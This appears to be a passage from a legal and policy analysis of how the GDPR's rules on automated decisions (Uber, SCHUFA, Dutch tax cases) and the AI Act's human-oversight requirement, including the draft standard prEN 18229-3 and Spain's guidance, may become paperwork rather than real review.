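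For *Privacy Law's False Promise*, Waldman also interviewed privacy professionals and executives at software vendors, and watched demonstrations of the vendors' products. Vendors offered to automate much of the record-keeping, including impact assessments. An assessment that should make a team reconsider its design could become a form that someone fills in after the product is finished.

These interviews are good evidence of how the failure occurs, but weaker evidence of how common it is in Europe. Waldman's subjects worked mainly in the American technology industry, including the law firms and vendors that serve it. Many of their companies had to follow the GDPR for European customers but did not deal daily with a European regulator or a works council. A German manufacturer or a Danish hospital could work quite differently. People who agree to talk about privacy at their company may also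 be unrepresentative.

### Changes beyond the paperwork

Some of the GDPR's effects went beyond documents. The IAPP estimated in 2019 that about 500,000 organisations in Europe had registered a data protection officer, the person responsible for advising on the law and monitoring compliance. But one outside consultant can serve many organisations, and Edelman would count a new office among the possible symbols of compliance. Regulators' resources also grew in Germany, where the state authorities' average budget per inhabitant almost tripled between 2014 and 2021, according to Gambato and colleagues.

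Third-party tracking fell only briefly under the GDPR. In *Privacy and Market Concentration*, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023) followed which outside technology companies more than 27,000 popular websites used. A week after the GDPR took effect, the websites used 15% fewer of these companies for visitors from the EU, but by the end of 2018 the overall reduction had disappeared. The timing suggests that many website owners removed trackers out of caution and put them back when no wave of fines followed.

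Companies made a more lasting change in how much data they kept. In *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production*, Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues (2024) used records from a large cloud computing provider to estimate that European firms reduced their stored data by 26% and their data processing by 15%, compared with similar American firms. This is the strongest evidence that compliance was not purely symbolic, because customers and regulators cannot normally see how much data a company stores, so storing less does little to make it look compliant. It is unclear from the estimate whether firms deleted their most sensitive data or only data they hardly used.

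Data inventories probably improved too, since the law requires most larger organisations to keep one and a company can't write a notice that meets the WhatsApp standard without it. But an inventory may be inaccurate, and large-scale checks of accuracy are hard to find. Overall, the evidence suggests that the GDPR changed some of what companies did with data, but increased their paperwork faster and more reliably than it changed their practices.

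### What providers must write for deployers

Article 13 of the AI Act creates the same tension. It requires providers of high-risk AI systems to supply instructions for use that are "concise, complete, correct and clear". The instructions must cover, among other things, the system's purpose, its accuracy, known circumstances that could create risks, and the human oversight measures under Article 14. The draft standard has its own clauses on this documentation.

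Privacy notices and instructions for AI systems, however, have different readers. A privacy notice is addressed to every website visitor, and most visitors have little reason to spend ten minutes on it. Instructions for a credit-scoring system go to a bank, which can ask the provider questions, request test results before it signs, and choose another product. The bank is also legally required to follow the instructions. The low readership of privacy notices is therefore a poor predictor of how carefully large deployers will read instructions.

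The GDPR's enforcement problem applies more closely to the AI Act. An authority can easily see that a system's instructions contain no accuracy figure, but it will struggle to judge whether a loan officer would understand the figure. Providers also have a reason to add warnings, because they can point to a warning if a deployer ignores it and something goes wrong. They will probably write long instructions that cover every required item, and some of these will be hard to use.

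Small companies and the overseers at large ones may be little better informed than WhatsApp's users. A company with 20 employees that buys hiring software will seldom have a specialist to study the instructions or the bargaining power to demand better ones. Even in a large bank, the lawyers and purchasing staff who read the instructions before the sale are usually not the people who oversee the system afterwards. A provider could test whether the instructions are clear by giving them to a few loan officers and asking when the system's scores are least reliable.

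## Human review of automated decisions under the GDPR

Article 22 of the GDPR, which covers automated decisions, is closer to the AI Act's human-oversight duty than the GDPR's rules on consent or privacy notices are. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Refusing a loan counts, while choosing an advertisement usually does not. Although the text describes a right, the Court of Justice treats it as a ban that applies whether or not anyone objects.

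Hogan Lovells' *Dutch DPA draft guidelines on the right to explanation in ADM* summarises the ban's three exceptions. An organisation may fully automate a significant decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law permits it, or if the person has given explicit consent. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. A law that permits automation must contain its own safeguards.

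### Why a nominal reviewer is attractive

Organisations can also avoid the ban without using an exception, because Article 22 does not cover a decision in which a person takes a real part. A rejected applicant may have fewer rights after a brief human review than after a fully automated decision. Adding a reviewer removes the duty to offer human intervention afterwards, and can also remove the duty to give "meaningful information about the logic involved", which the GDPR guarantees only for fully automated decisions.

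Suppose a bank receives 420 loan applications a day. One employee working seven hours could review them all at a minute each, while spending ten minutes on each would take ten employees. Both arrangements produce 420 records of a human decision, so if nobody outside the bank can tell which one it used, the bank can save nine salaries by choosing the quicker review.

Palmiotto (2024), in *When is a decision automated*, uses evidence from migration and asylum to argue that the legal categories fit poorly in practice, where software often assists officials instead of replacing them. An official who follows the software's recommendation in nearly every case has technically made the decision, even if the software determined the result.

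In guidelines issued in February 2018, three months before the GDPR began to apply, the EU's data protection authorities wrote that an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 "by fabricating human involvement". Oversight had to be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture". The reviewer needed the authority and competence to change the decision, and had to consider all the relevant data. Routinely applying a computer's output without any influence on the result did not count as human involvement. The authorities also expected organisations to record in their impact assessments how much people were involved in decisions, and at what stage.

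Regulators use the test of meaningful human intervention to judge whether a person actually reviewed an automated decision or merely approved it. The test comes from guidelines that ruled out the crudest evasions but set no minimum time per case and no method for measuring a reviewer's influence.

### The Uber and Ola drivers

The ride-hailing company Uber closed several drivers' accounts for alleged fraud, and four of them went to court in Amsterdam to find out how it had made those decisions. Uber replied that its employees had reviewed the cases. The district court accepted this in 2021, but on 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that the reviews were only a symbolic act, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023).

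Uber had not explained what qualifications or knowledge its reviewers had. It had also cut the drivers off without personal contact, according to the case summary in WageIndicator's *April 2023*. The judges expected Uber to prove that a person had made a real contribution, and it could not. They also refused to let Uber withhold all information about the decisions as a trade secret. BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment* reports that three of the four drivers won their claims for information, while the evidence for the fourth was insufficient.

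On the same day, the court ruled on a similar request by drivers for Ola, a competitor. According to WageIndicator, they wanted information on processes including Ola's "fraud probability score", its "earning profile" of each driver and its allocation of rides. The court treated these processes as automated decisions too, so the rule covered more than dismissals.

The rulings gave drivers a right to information but did not restore their accounts. Uber was slow to provide the information, and in October 2023 the district court ordered it to pay €584,000 for failing to comply, plus €4,000 for each further day of non-compliance, according to *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply*, published by the drivers' union ADCU.

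A much larger penalty followed in August 2026, when the Dutch Data Protection Authority fined Uber €824,990,000. The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers and concerned events between 2018 and 2022, according to the EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. Uber's software had suspended drivers on suspicion of fraud or for low customer ratings, and had permanently removed those whose ratings stayed low. Uber had also not told drivers enough about this. The fine was the second-largest under the GDPR, according to Sterling's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. Uber has appealed.

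The fine shows that ignoring Article 22 can be expensive, but is weak evidence that regulators can detect a nominal reviewer. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) explains that the Dutch authority relied on "the complete absence of human intervention". The authority's deputy chair, Monique Verdier, said a human should have reviewed the decisions first, according to Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026). Another company's cheapest response would be to add a reviewer who approves everything. An authority would then have to examine the reviewer's work, as the Amsterdam court did in the earlier case.

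Some automated decisions are made too often for even a nominal human review. In a collective claim against Uber in 2026, the foundation WIE International argues that the company also breaches Article 22 by automatically setting drivers' pay and allocating rides. Uber makes these decisions for every ride, so reviewing each one beforehand would be impractical.

### When a credit score is the decision

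Splitting an automated decision between two companies can leave neither responsible for it. SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency, scores people on how likely they are to repay loans. After a lender refused someone a loan, the applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA gave only general information and argued that it supplied the score but the lender made the decision.

In December 2023 the Court of Justice rejected this division. It held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the company that receives the score "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The German court had found that a low score led a bank to refuse a consumer loan in almost every case. If only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, the applicant could have asked the bank for an explanation, but only SCHUFA had it.

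In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) interpret the ruling to mean that a decision can be automated even if the responsible person has both the formal and the practical power to decide otherwise. Their reason is that the Court looked at the whole process of granting a loan. The ruling supports looking beyond the reviewer's formal authority, but the Court was deciding whether SCHUFA's score counted as a decision and did not examine how a careful bank employee might have reviewed it. It remains uncertain how much independent review a lender must carry out before it no longer "draws strongly" on a score.

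If a bank's reviewers see 1,000 applications with low scores and reject 980, they may be deferring to the scores, or the scores may be accurate and the reviewers may have independently reached the same conclusions. The 98% rejection rate is consistent with either explanation. Checking the reviewers' authority and training would not show which is correct, since well-trained people with full authority can still defer.

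The Court's February 2025 ruling in Dun & Bradstreet Austria made fully automated decisions easier to challenge. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract that would have cost €10 a month, because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The Court held that the customer was entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, but showing how different data would have changed the result could be. If a company claims that the explanation contains trade secrets, it must give the disputed information to the authority or court, which weighs the competing interests.

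Such an explanation could, for example, help an applicant notice that the agency had recorded the wrong income. But because the right to an explanation depends on Article 22, the ruling also gives companies more reason to show that a human made the decision.

### Questions about time, authority, information and records

The Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, has done the most detailed work on what real review requires. It published a consultation draft, *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), in March and announced the final version that July in *Better decision-making with AI* (2025). The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, published its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) in May. The checklist builds on an earlier EDPS report, *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making*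 (2025).

| | Dutch authority's draft (2025) | EDPS checklist (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Time | How long do reviewers have for each case? Must they complete a minimum number a day? | A maximum workload per shift, no other tasks during review, and breaks for those who handle high-stakes or distressing cases |
| Authority | Can reviewers overrule the algorithm? How often do they, and does it harm them? | A written power to override, and a power to halt the whole system without reprisal |
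| Information | Can reviewers see the algorithm's data and obtain more? Do they know how often it errs? | Plain-language reasons and a confidence score with each output |
| Records | A written policy, an impact assessment, and counts of overrides and complaints | A record and analysis of every override, and audits of a sample of decisions, for example 10% |

The Dutch authority explains why a reviewer may need information that the algorithm lacks. In one of its examples, software flags a warehouse employee as an underperformer for starting late, and the reviewer notices that the employee had a dentist's appointment. In another, a manager has enough information to see that the software has flagged the wrong person, but has no practical way to act on it because the manager never learned how to correct the record.

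Recording corrections can weaken a reviewer's authority. The draft describes a Polish employment service whose handbook stated that the system recorded every correction staff made. A trainer warned them not to correct the profiles because the ministry would check and they would have to explain themselves. Staff rarely overrode the algorithm. The EDPS recommends recording all overrides, which could have the same effect if nobody examines the cases that reviewers accepted. It also recommends including different kinds of outcome in each audit sample, which reduces this risk.

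Both bodies also suggest tests that would help an organisation tell whether reviewers are judging independently or deferring to the algorithm. Reviewers can decide some cases before they see the algorithm's answer, so that the organisation can compare the two. The organisation can also insert deliberate errors. In the example of the 1,000 low scores, the bank could plant 20 files with obvious mistakes. Reviewers' usual agreement with the score would be reassuring if they caught 16 of them, but not if they caught only one. The bank would need to remove the planted errors before it acted on any decision, so that they did not affect a real applicant.

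Override counts are much easier to collect, but they cannot replace such a test. DLA Piper's *Human Oversight in Automated Decision-Making* (2026) points out that an override rate near zero may mean that the software is excellent or that reviewers trust it too much. Setting a target rate of, say, 5% would be harmful, because reviewers could meet it by overturning correct decisions.

Neither document is binding. The Dutch authority wrote that its draft was "not a checklist" and that no single review time would suit every decision. The EDPS offers its list for self-assessment, not as a formal test of compliance. Spain's regulator, the AEPD, recommends a looser assessment of the reviewer's authority, competence, capacity, diligence and independence in *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*.

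Edelman's theory suggests that companies will be tempted to treat the EDPS document as a compliance test anyway. A vendor could easily turn its roughly 40 items into a form. The result would depend on which items auditors prioritised. An organisation can easily put an override button within reach, but measuring how many planted errors its staff catch could force it to hire more people.

Some organisations doubt that guidance can solve the problem for every kind of software. According to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator publishes responses on human oversight in AI decision making*, respondents to the Dutch consultation said that meaningful intervention becomes impossible when an algorithm relies on incomprehensible data and processes. Several pointed to techniques for explaining outputs. A reviewer can sometimes judge the case independently without an explanation, but then the software saves little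 work. The EDPS adds that a system needing frequent human correction is not ready for use.

### The Dutch tax administration's selection tools

After SCHUFA, the Dutch government doubted whether its tax administration could lawfully continue to use automated tools to select people for checks. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens advised in *Advies artikel 22 AVG en geautomatiseerde selectie-instrumenten* (2024) that the administration could do so without a specific law under certain conditions, including meaningful human intervention before any significant consequence for the person selected. *Verwerking en bescherming persoonsgegevens* (2025), by the Staatssecretaris van Justitie en Veiligheid, records that a member of parliament asked whether the European interpretation was stricter than this advice.

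The authority then asked the tax administration what it was doing in practice. Its August 2025 letter, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Verzoek tot het maken van een plan* (2025), reports more than 100 selection tools in use. For over half of them, the selection criteria rested on general experience or had no documented basis. In some cases no human intervened, or the tax administration did not know whether anyone did. The lack of human review was not necessarily unlawful, because some selections have no significant effect on anyone. But the tax administration could not show which selections needed human review and which of those received it.

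The Belastingdienst, the Dutch tax administration, listed this among three serious concerns in its response. People did not always intervene meaningfully after a selection, or the organisation could not yet demonstrate that they had. Seven years after the GDPR began to apply, this large public body had yet to establish where people took part in its decisions. The authority demanded a plan by 1 December 2025 and promised to monitor how the tax administration carried it out.

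### Why meeting Article 14 does not settle Article 22

As worded, Article 22 is about whether a person took part in a decision, whereas Article 14 of the AI Act requires that people can oversee the system effectively. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, explain the difference by associating Article 22 with a gate and Article 14 with a switch. A person is a gate if the process cannot produce a decision without them, and a switch if the process runs by default but they can stop or change it.

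A bank might use a lending system that approves and rejects applications by itself while a trained overseer watches for unusual patterns and can stop it at any time. This arrangement might satisfy Article 14 of the AI Act, particularly if tests showed that the overseer noticed errors quickly. But nobody considers the individual applications, so each rejection is still fully automated and the bank needs one of the exceptions in Article 22 of the GDPR.

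Conversely, a bank employee might review each application carefully enough to take it outside Article 22, yet never notice that the system had begun to reject too many people from one district. That pattern would appear only across thousands of cases. If the provider had given nobody a way to monitor it, the system could fail Article 14 despite these reviews.

Baum and Laux draw the contrast more sharply than the law does. The 2018 guidelines and the Amsterdam rulings already require a reviewer to do more than be present, and SCHUFA focuses on how heavily a decision depends on the software. Article 14 also requires a human checkpoint, the double check of biometric matches. Baum and Laux do not claim to define the AI Act's terms, and they accept that one person can hold both roles. But they warn that someone who must keep the process moving may lose the distance needed to criticise it.

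Laux and Ruschemeier reach a similar conclusion from SCHUFA. They argue that a decision may still be automated under Article 22 even if the provider and deployer meet the AI Act's human-oversight duties. They acknowledge that the EU's data protection authorities were more optimistic in 2021, writing that qualified oversight could ensure respect for Article 22. The positions are compatible, because oversight that includes a real review of each case can satisfy both laws. The argument that meeting one duty does not guarantee meeting the other is therefore strong, although the same careful reviewer may often help an organisation meet both.

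The GDPR could limit the effect of a weak oversight standard under the AI Act. Meeting that standard creates no presumption of compliance with the GDPR, so a data protection authority could still find that a bank's reviewers oversaw its decisions in name only. The authority could do this only for significant decisions about people that involve personal data, which would exclude, for example, a poorly supervised safety component in a machine.

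Legal scholars have also questioned whether either law's demands on the human reviewer are realistic. In *A Warm Body in the Loop* (Verfassungsblog, 2025), Sebastian Schwemer and Ida Koivisto criticise the AI Act for presuming "almost superhuman capacities" in overseers. They suggest that clearer common definitions across EU laws could help, but doubt that these would be enough. *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* calls instead for continuous assessment of whether human control works, and warns that poor oversight could make matters worse for the people affected. Continuous assessment is more useful for detecting rubber-stamping, because an inattentive reviewer can meet any definition on paper.

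### What the data omnibus would change

The Commission's data omnibus proposal, which is not yet law, would also rewrite the opening of Article 22. The article now gives people a right not to be subject to fully automated decisions, but it would instead list the conditions under which organisations may make them. The three exceptions would remain, but the one for contracts would become easier to use. In the 2018 guidelines, the authorities interpreted "necessary" narrowly, so a company could not rely on this exception if an effective, less intrusive method was available. Under the proposal, full automation could be necessary for a contract even if a human could have made the decision.

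The proposal would reduce the incentive to appoint a nominal reviewer. A lender could openly automate its decisions and offer human intervention to applicants who asked for it, instead of paying someone to approve every score. Those applicants would keep the right to contest the decision and receive an explanation. But many people do not challenge a refusal, so fewer cases would receive any human attention. The AI Act's separate oversight duty for high-risk systems such as credit scoring would remain, and would matter more.

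### Who could recognise a nominal review

Regulators and judges have had more influence over the meaning of human intervention than they had over the first cookie banners. The 2018 guidelines ruled out token human review before the GDPR applied, and no trade association produced a common format for human review, whereas IAB Europe produced one for consent. Companies were still the first to interpret the requirement in practice. Uber presented its staff reviews as sufficient, and a district court initially agreed, much as American judges had accepted employers' grievance procedures.

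An organisation that treats human review of automated decisions as a formality saves on wages, as a deployer would with weak oversight under the AI Act. It may also avoid its duties to explain a decision and let people contest it, and it can present the reviewer as evidence that it took care.

The failure is very hard for outsiders to recognise. The drivers knew they had lost their accounts but had to go to court to learn how. Laux and Ruschemeier consider it almost impossible for an outsider to prove that a human actually made a decision. The Dutch tax case suggests that even the organisation may not know whether a human did, unless someone requires it to find out.

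Correction has come mainly from courts and regulators that demanded evidence from the organisation. The EDPB reports that Uber has stopped the violations for which the Dutch authority fined it, which is a change in practice and not just in paperwork. But the French drivers complained in 2020 and the fine came in 2026. The fine was also for decisions made without any human reviewer, which are the easiest violations to identify. In the Amsterdam case, where reviewers did exist, the drivers won because Uber had to show what those reviewers contributed. If the court had presumed the reviews were genuine, it would probably have ruled for Uber.

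## The draft European standard on human oversight

The draft standard prEN 18229-3 is the best direct evidence of how providers will carry out Article 14. CEN and CENELEC intend it to turn the duty of effective oversight into requirements that a provider can follow and an auditor can check. If the Commission cites the final version, providers that follow it will have a presumption of conformity.

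The German standards body sells the draft from €105.20, but its contents list, DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), is free. The list gives the title and page number of every clause, but none of the requirements. The titles show which subjects the committee chose to regulate. Without the full text, a reader can only infer how strict the clauses are from those titles, the law and the Commission's criteria for standards.

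### From a combined draft to a separate standard

The Commission first requested AI standards in May 2023, more than a year before the AI Act became law, and wanted them by April 2025, according to the Council of the EU. In 2025 it replaced the request with one that matched the final law and moved the deadline to August 2026. JTC 21, a joint committee of the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, is drafting the standards. According to the European Commission, about a dozen of its officials reviewed all the drafts in February 2025 and found problems with their level of detail, structure and scope, and with how they fitted together.

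At the end of 2025, one draft standard still covered human oversight, logging and transparency. The European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) reports that the working group settled the last requests for changes in January 2026 and sent the combined draft to the Commission. The committee then divided it. In March a Serbian catalogue entry, ISS's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), listed a new Part 3 that covered transparency and human oversight but not logging. By 29 May, when DIN began its own project, Part 3 covered only human oversight. The Commission can therefore cite or reject the oversight standard separately.

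The draft then went to public enquiry, in which national standards bodies collect comments and vote. The German enquiry ran until 7 October 2026, according to DIN. In Britain, BSI's page for the draft, *BS EN 18229-3 AI trustworthiness framework*, showed four comments in early August. CEN and CENELEC had apparently not announced the outcome by early December.

A positive enquiry result could lead to a standard quickly. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC adopted an "exceptional and temporary measure" to speed up the AI standards. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that a draft can skip the formal vote after a positive enquiry, and the committee then deals with the comments in the next version. If the oversight draft takes this route, a weakness that commenters have already pointed out could remain in a standard that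 carries the presumption of conformity, although the Commission could still refuse to cite the standard.

The first AI Act standard to complete the process had more difficulty getting through it. It covers quality management, meaning how a provider organises its design, testing and documentation. When its enquiry closed at the end of January 2026, the draft had received 1,288 comments and too little support, both in the number of countries in favour and in their share of the population. The committee revised the draft and sent it to a formal vote, according to CEN-CENELEC's *European standards supporting the AI Act*. Digital Policy Alert dates its adoption as EN 18286 to 12 July 2026. It became applicable as a harmonised standard on 14 October.

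CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* ties the standard to Article 17, the Act's requirement for a quality management system. EN 18286 gives no presumption of conformity with Article 14, so a provider that follows it can show that it has orderly procedures but still has to show that people can oversee its product.

EN 18286 was cited about eight and a half months after its enquiry ended. The same interval from 7 October 2026 would end in June 2027, more than five months before Article 14 begins to apply to hiring and credit-scoring systems. This is a rough estimate, because disagreements about human oversight could be easier or harder to settle.

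### The clauses set against Article 14

The draft is written mainly for providers. It apparently calls the overseer the "designated person", a term that appears in several titles. The first two columns below list the main parts of Article 14 alongside the draft's clauses, and the third is inferred from the titles.

| Article 14 | Clauses in the draft | What they probably require |
|---|---|---|
| Measures in proportion to the risk (paragraph 3) | Risk scenarios; reaction timeframe; infeasibility of real-time intervention; overload and conflict; review of oversight assignments | Mostly documents |
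| Measures built in or left to the deployer (paragraph 3) | Retrospective review; alert-triggered intervention; continuous monitoring; conditions and limits for deployers' measures | Functions and documents |
| Understanding the system and its output (4a and 4c) | Interpretation support; training material; instructions for use | Functions and documents |
| Automation bias (4b) | Awareness; testing | A document or on-screen warning, and a test |
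| Rejecting an output (4d) | Disregard; override; reverse | Functions |
| Intervening or stopping (4e) | Safe state transition | A function |
| Two-person check for biometric matches (paragraph 5) | Prevention of unreviewed outputs; review process and interface; independence, documentation and competence | Functions and documents |

Five clause titles contain the word "documentation" and one contains "testing". Other clauses may also require tests, since a provider cannot state a credible reaction time without taking measurements. But the titles suggest that an auditor will mostly read files and try out controls.

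The clauses on risk go further than the Act. Article 14, for example, does not mention reaction time. Suppose an AI system regulates the pressure in a gas network, and a fault takes 40 seconds to become dangerous. If an operator needs 90 seconds to notice the alarm, understand it and act, a stop button will not prevent the accident. A provider that had to compare the two times would discover this before selling the system. The clause on "technical infeasibility of real-time human intervention" presumably covers such cases. The provider might add an automatic shut-off and have a person review the event afterwards.

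Providers could also use that clause as an excuse to avoid human oversight. Automated decisions are often fast only because the provider designed them that way. A hiring system can reject an applicant in a second, but no harm is done if the rejection waits a day for a recruiter to review it. A good clause would let providers claim that oversight is infeasible only where delay itself causes harm. The clause's title does not show whether it includes this limit.

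The clause on "overload and conflict" deals with another weakness of the law, which sets no limit on an overseer's workload. If a system raises 30 alarms an hour and each takes three minutes to assess, one operator faces 90 minutes of work every hour. The standard could require the provider to calculate this and tell the deployer how many alarms one person can handle. It probably cannot set how many people a bank employs. Under the Commission's checklist for reviewing standards, requirements should concern the product's design and properties, not a company's competence or resources. If a bank gave one reviewer five thousand applications a day, that would still have to be addressed under Article 26.

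The draft has three categories of oversight measure. At a bank, retrospective review might mean that an employee checks a sample of last week's refusals. Alert-triggered intervention might mean that the system holds back an application when important data are missing, and continuous monitoring might mean that someone watches approval rates by district throughout the day. These measures catch different mistakes. A sample can reveal a steady bias that no single alert would. Alerts depend on the system detecting a problem with its own processing, so an error made with high confidence may never trigger one.

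Retrospective review is probably the cheapest for a deployer, because nobody has to be on duty when the system decides. It works for mistakes that a company can undo. A bank can reopen a refused loan application, though the applicant may have lost the house in the meantime. An employer can do little for a rejected candidate once someone else has the job. If providers can freely choose retrospective review for such decisions, they could meet the standard with oversight that comes too late for the people affected. The reaction-timeframe clause should prevent that if it ties the choice of measure to how quickly harm becomes irreversible.

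Providers may also prefer to leave oversight to deployers, because writing an instruction costs less than building a control. The draft has a clause on the conditions for doing this and another, titled "limitations on residual risk", that probably limits the risk a provider may leave for deployers to manage. If the second clause is strict, it could be one of the most useful parts of the standard, since Article 14 leaves the choice of measures largely to the provider.

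The most concrete requirements are likely to be those for functions that let a person reject an output. The Act uses "disregard", "override" and "reverse" without defining them, and the draft gives each its own clause. In lending, an employee might disregard a score by deciding from the application alone, override it by changing a refusal to an approval before the letter goes out, or reverse it by withdrawing a refusal already sent. A system could easily let the employee disregard a score but not reverse a refusal, for example because it had already passed the refusal on to a credit agency.

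Stopping a system safely can take more than halting it. A lending system can halt and leave applications in a queue for staff, but a medical pump that halts may endanger the patient, so its safe state might be a low fixed dose or a switch to manual control. The title "safe state transition" suggests that the committee has considered this and does not regard every stop button as sufficient.

An auditor can check all these functions in a demonstration, much as a researcher can check a cookie banner for a "reject" button. Providers will therefore probably build them, and they will probably work. The clause on automation bias covers whether overseers use them when they should.

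### The clause on testing

The draft deals with automation bias under two headings, "awareness of automation bias" and "testing for automation bias". Both begin on page 21, as does the next clause, on interpreting outputs, so the draft gives less than a page to the problem that most threatens to make oversight a formality. A short clause can still be demanding. A one-sentence requirement that overseers catch at least 80% of planted errors, for example, would do more against automation bias than a long discussion of awareness.

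The title leaves open what the provider has to test. The provider could recruit people like the expected overseers and test them with planted errors, as the Dutch authority and the EDPS suggest for reviewers. It could also compare two versions of the screen and keep the one with fewer missed errors, or ask a few employees whether they noticed the warning about trusting the system too much and record their answers. All three are arguably tests for automation bias, but only the first two measure what overseers do.

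Under the Commission's checklist, tests in a harmonised standard should be reproducible and demonstrate compliance in an objectively verifiable way, and the text should leave no room for arbitrary choices. A pass mark is therefore desirable, but it is hard to write because human performance varies too much for a small test to meet these criteria. If overseers catch 16 of 20 planted errors, the measured detection rate is 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 58% to 92%. A second laboratory could test the same product and get a clearly different result. With 160 of 200 caught, the interval narrows to between 74% and 85%. Even these ranges assume that every error is equally difficult and that the participants resemble the people who will do the job.

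The committee could avoid the difficulty by standardising the test method without setting a pass mark. A provider would have to run a planted-error test of a specified size and publish the detection rate in the instructions for use. A bank could compare products, and an authority could ask the bank why it had bought the one with the lowest rate. This would satisfy the demand for reproducible methods better than an arbitrary pass mark, although a provider with a poor result could still sell its system.

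The checklist also discourages standards from interpreting legal requirements, so the committee has little freedom to define "effectively" and can only list technical requirements. If those requirements cover only files and buttons, the presumption of conformity will in practice let most providers treat having them as effective oversight. The testing clause is therefore more important than its length suggests.

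A test before sale measures only how well people use an interface for a few hours, when they know someone is watching. A bank employee in the third year of the job, with a queue of applications and few recent errors, may pay much less attention. To measure that, the deployer would have to repeat the test with its own staff, but the draft is not primarily intended for deployers.

### Two people for every biometric match

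The one precise rule in Article 14, the two-person check on remote biometric identification, is easy to build into software. The draft's clause on "technical prevention of unreviewed identification outputs" probably requires the system to withhold a match until two people have confirmed it. For example, a store's security staff would not receive an alert about a supposed shoplifter if only one person had confirmed the match.

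The second person helps less if both reviewers tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose each reviewer wrongly confirms 20% of the system's false matches. If their errors are independent, both will confirm only 20% of that 20%, or 4%. Of 1,000 false matches, one reviewer would let through 200, while two would let through 40.

In reality some false matches are much harder than others, because the person on camera looks like the person in the database. Assume that a fifth of the false matches are lookalikes, which each reviewer confirms 80% of the time, and that each reviewer confirms 5% of the rest. The average reviewer still errs on 20%:

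0.2 × 0.80 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.20

But both reviewers now err on far more than 4%:

0.2 × 0.80² + 0.8 × 0.05² = 0.128 + 0.002 = 0.13

In general, the share that both reviewers pass equals the square of the average error rate plus the variance of that rate across matches. Here the two terms are 0.04 and 0.09. A second reviewer adds less when difficulty varies more between matches.

| Reviewers who must all confirm | False matches passed per 1,000, all equally hard | False matches passed per 1,000, a fifth lookalikes |
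|---|---|---|
| One | 200 | 200 |
| Two | 40 | 130 |
| Three | 8 | about 100 |

A better remedy is to give the reviewers evidence that does not depend on the face, such as proof that the person in the database was in another city. Adding a third reviewer helps little, and hiding the first reviewer's answer from the second does not solve the problem, because these figures already assume that the two work separately.

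Hiding the first reviewer's answer from the second does prevent another failure. Without any lookalikes, two reviewers working separately would pass 40 false matches in 1,000. If the second reviewer sees the first reviewer's confirmations and goes along with 60% of the mistaken ones, they would pass 120. The draft's clause on "manual reviewer independence mechanisms" is probably meant to prevent this. An auditor could check that the screen hides the first answer, but reviewers who sit near each other could still discuss the match.

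Requiring a second reviewer to confirm each match also means rejecting more true matches. If each reviewer wrongly rejects 10% of true matches, independently of the other, the pair rejects 19%. The Act accepts this loss to reduce wrongful stops.

The Act's clearest oversight rule, the second verification, may not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where a mistake can do the most harm. AESIA (2025), Spain's agency for supervising AI, gives border control as a typical example of biometric identification. A wrong match there may lead to an arrest or a refused entry, whereas a wrong match in a shop may lead to an embarrassing conversation. The exemption removes only the second verification, so the rest of Article 14 still applies.

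About two of the draft's roughly thirteen pages of oversight requirements cover these systems. One clause covers the reviewers' competence, a subject that the Commission's checklist would normally exclude from a product standard. The Act itself requires competent reviewers for these systems, so the Commission may accept the clause. If it does, the committee could argue for similar clauses on overseers in general.

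### Spain's guideline

AESIA published its guide to Article 14 on 10 December 2025, while the draft European standard still combined oversight with logging and transparency. The guide came out of a pilot in which companies worked with regulators on the Act's requirements. It is not binding, and AESIA intends to update it as the standards develop. It uses two invented examples, a system that grants social aid and a smart insulin pump.

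The Spanish guide is more specific about automation bias than the titles of the European draft. It recommends a "forced error mode", which deliberately produces wrong outputs to test whether users notice. Because the mode is part of the system, a deployer could run it repeatedly to measure the attention of the staff who actually do the job, which a laboratory test before sale cannot do. For the insulin pump, the errors would have to appear in a simulation, since a wrong dose could injure a patient.

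AESIA also asks that everyone who works with the system be trained and then evaluated on whether they have understood it. In the social aid example, officials should see how accurate the system's predictions of hardship were, and whether similar families receive similar predictions. This would help them notice patterns that they could not see in any single application. Families who are refused should learn why, and what would have changed the result.

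Other parts of the guide would be easy to satisfy in form only. It calls for "human presence at some point in the process", which a person who approves everything can provide. It describes the powers to reject an output and to stop the system as those that "absolutely determine the level of human oversight". An overseer needs these powers but cannot use them to correct an error they have not noticed. AESIA also summarises paragraph 3 as requiring the provider to supply measures and the deployer to implement them. A provider relying on this summary might overlook the safer option of building the measures into the system.

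The guide has a self-assessment questionnaire and recommends a governance structure that includes managers, technicians, lawyers and auditors. Edelman would recognise these as forms that organisations can copy from one another. A small company without a specialist will probably start with the questionnaire because it is the quickest part to complete, whereas the forced error mode requires the provider to change the software.

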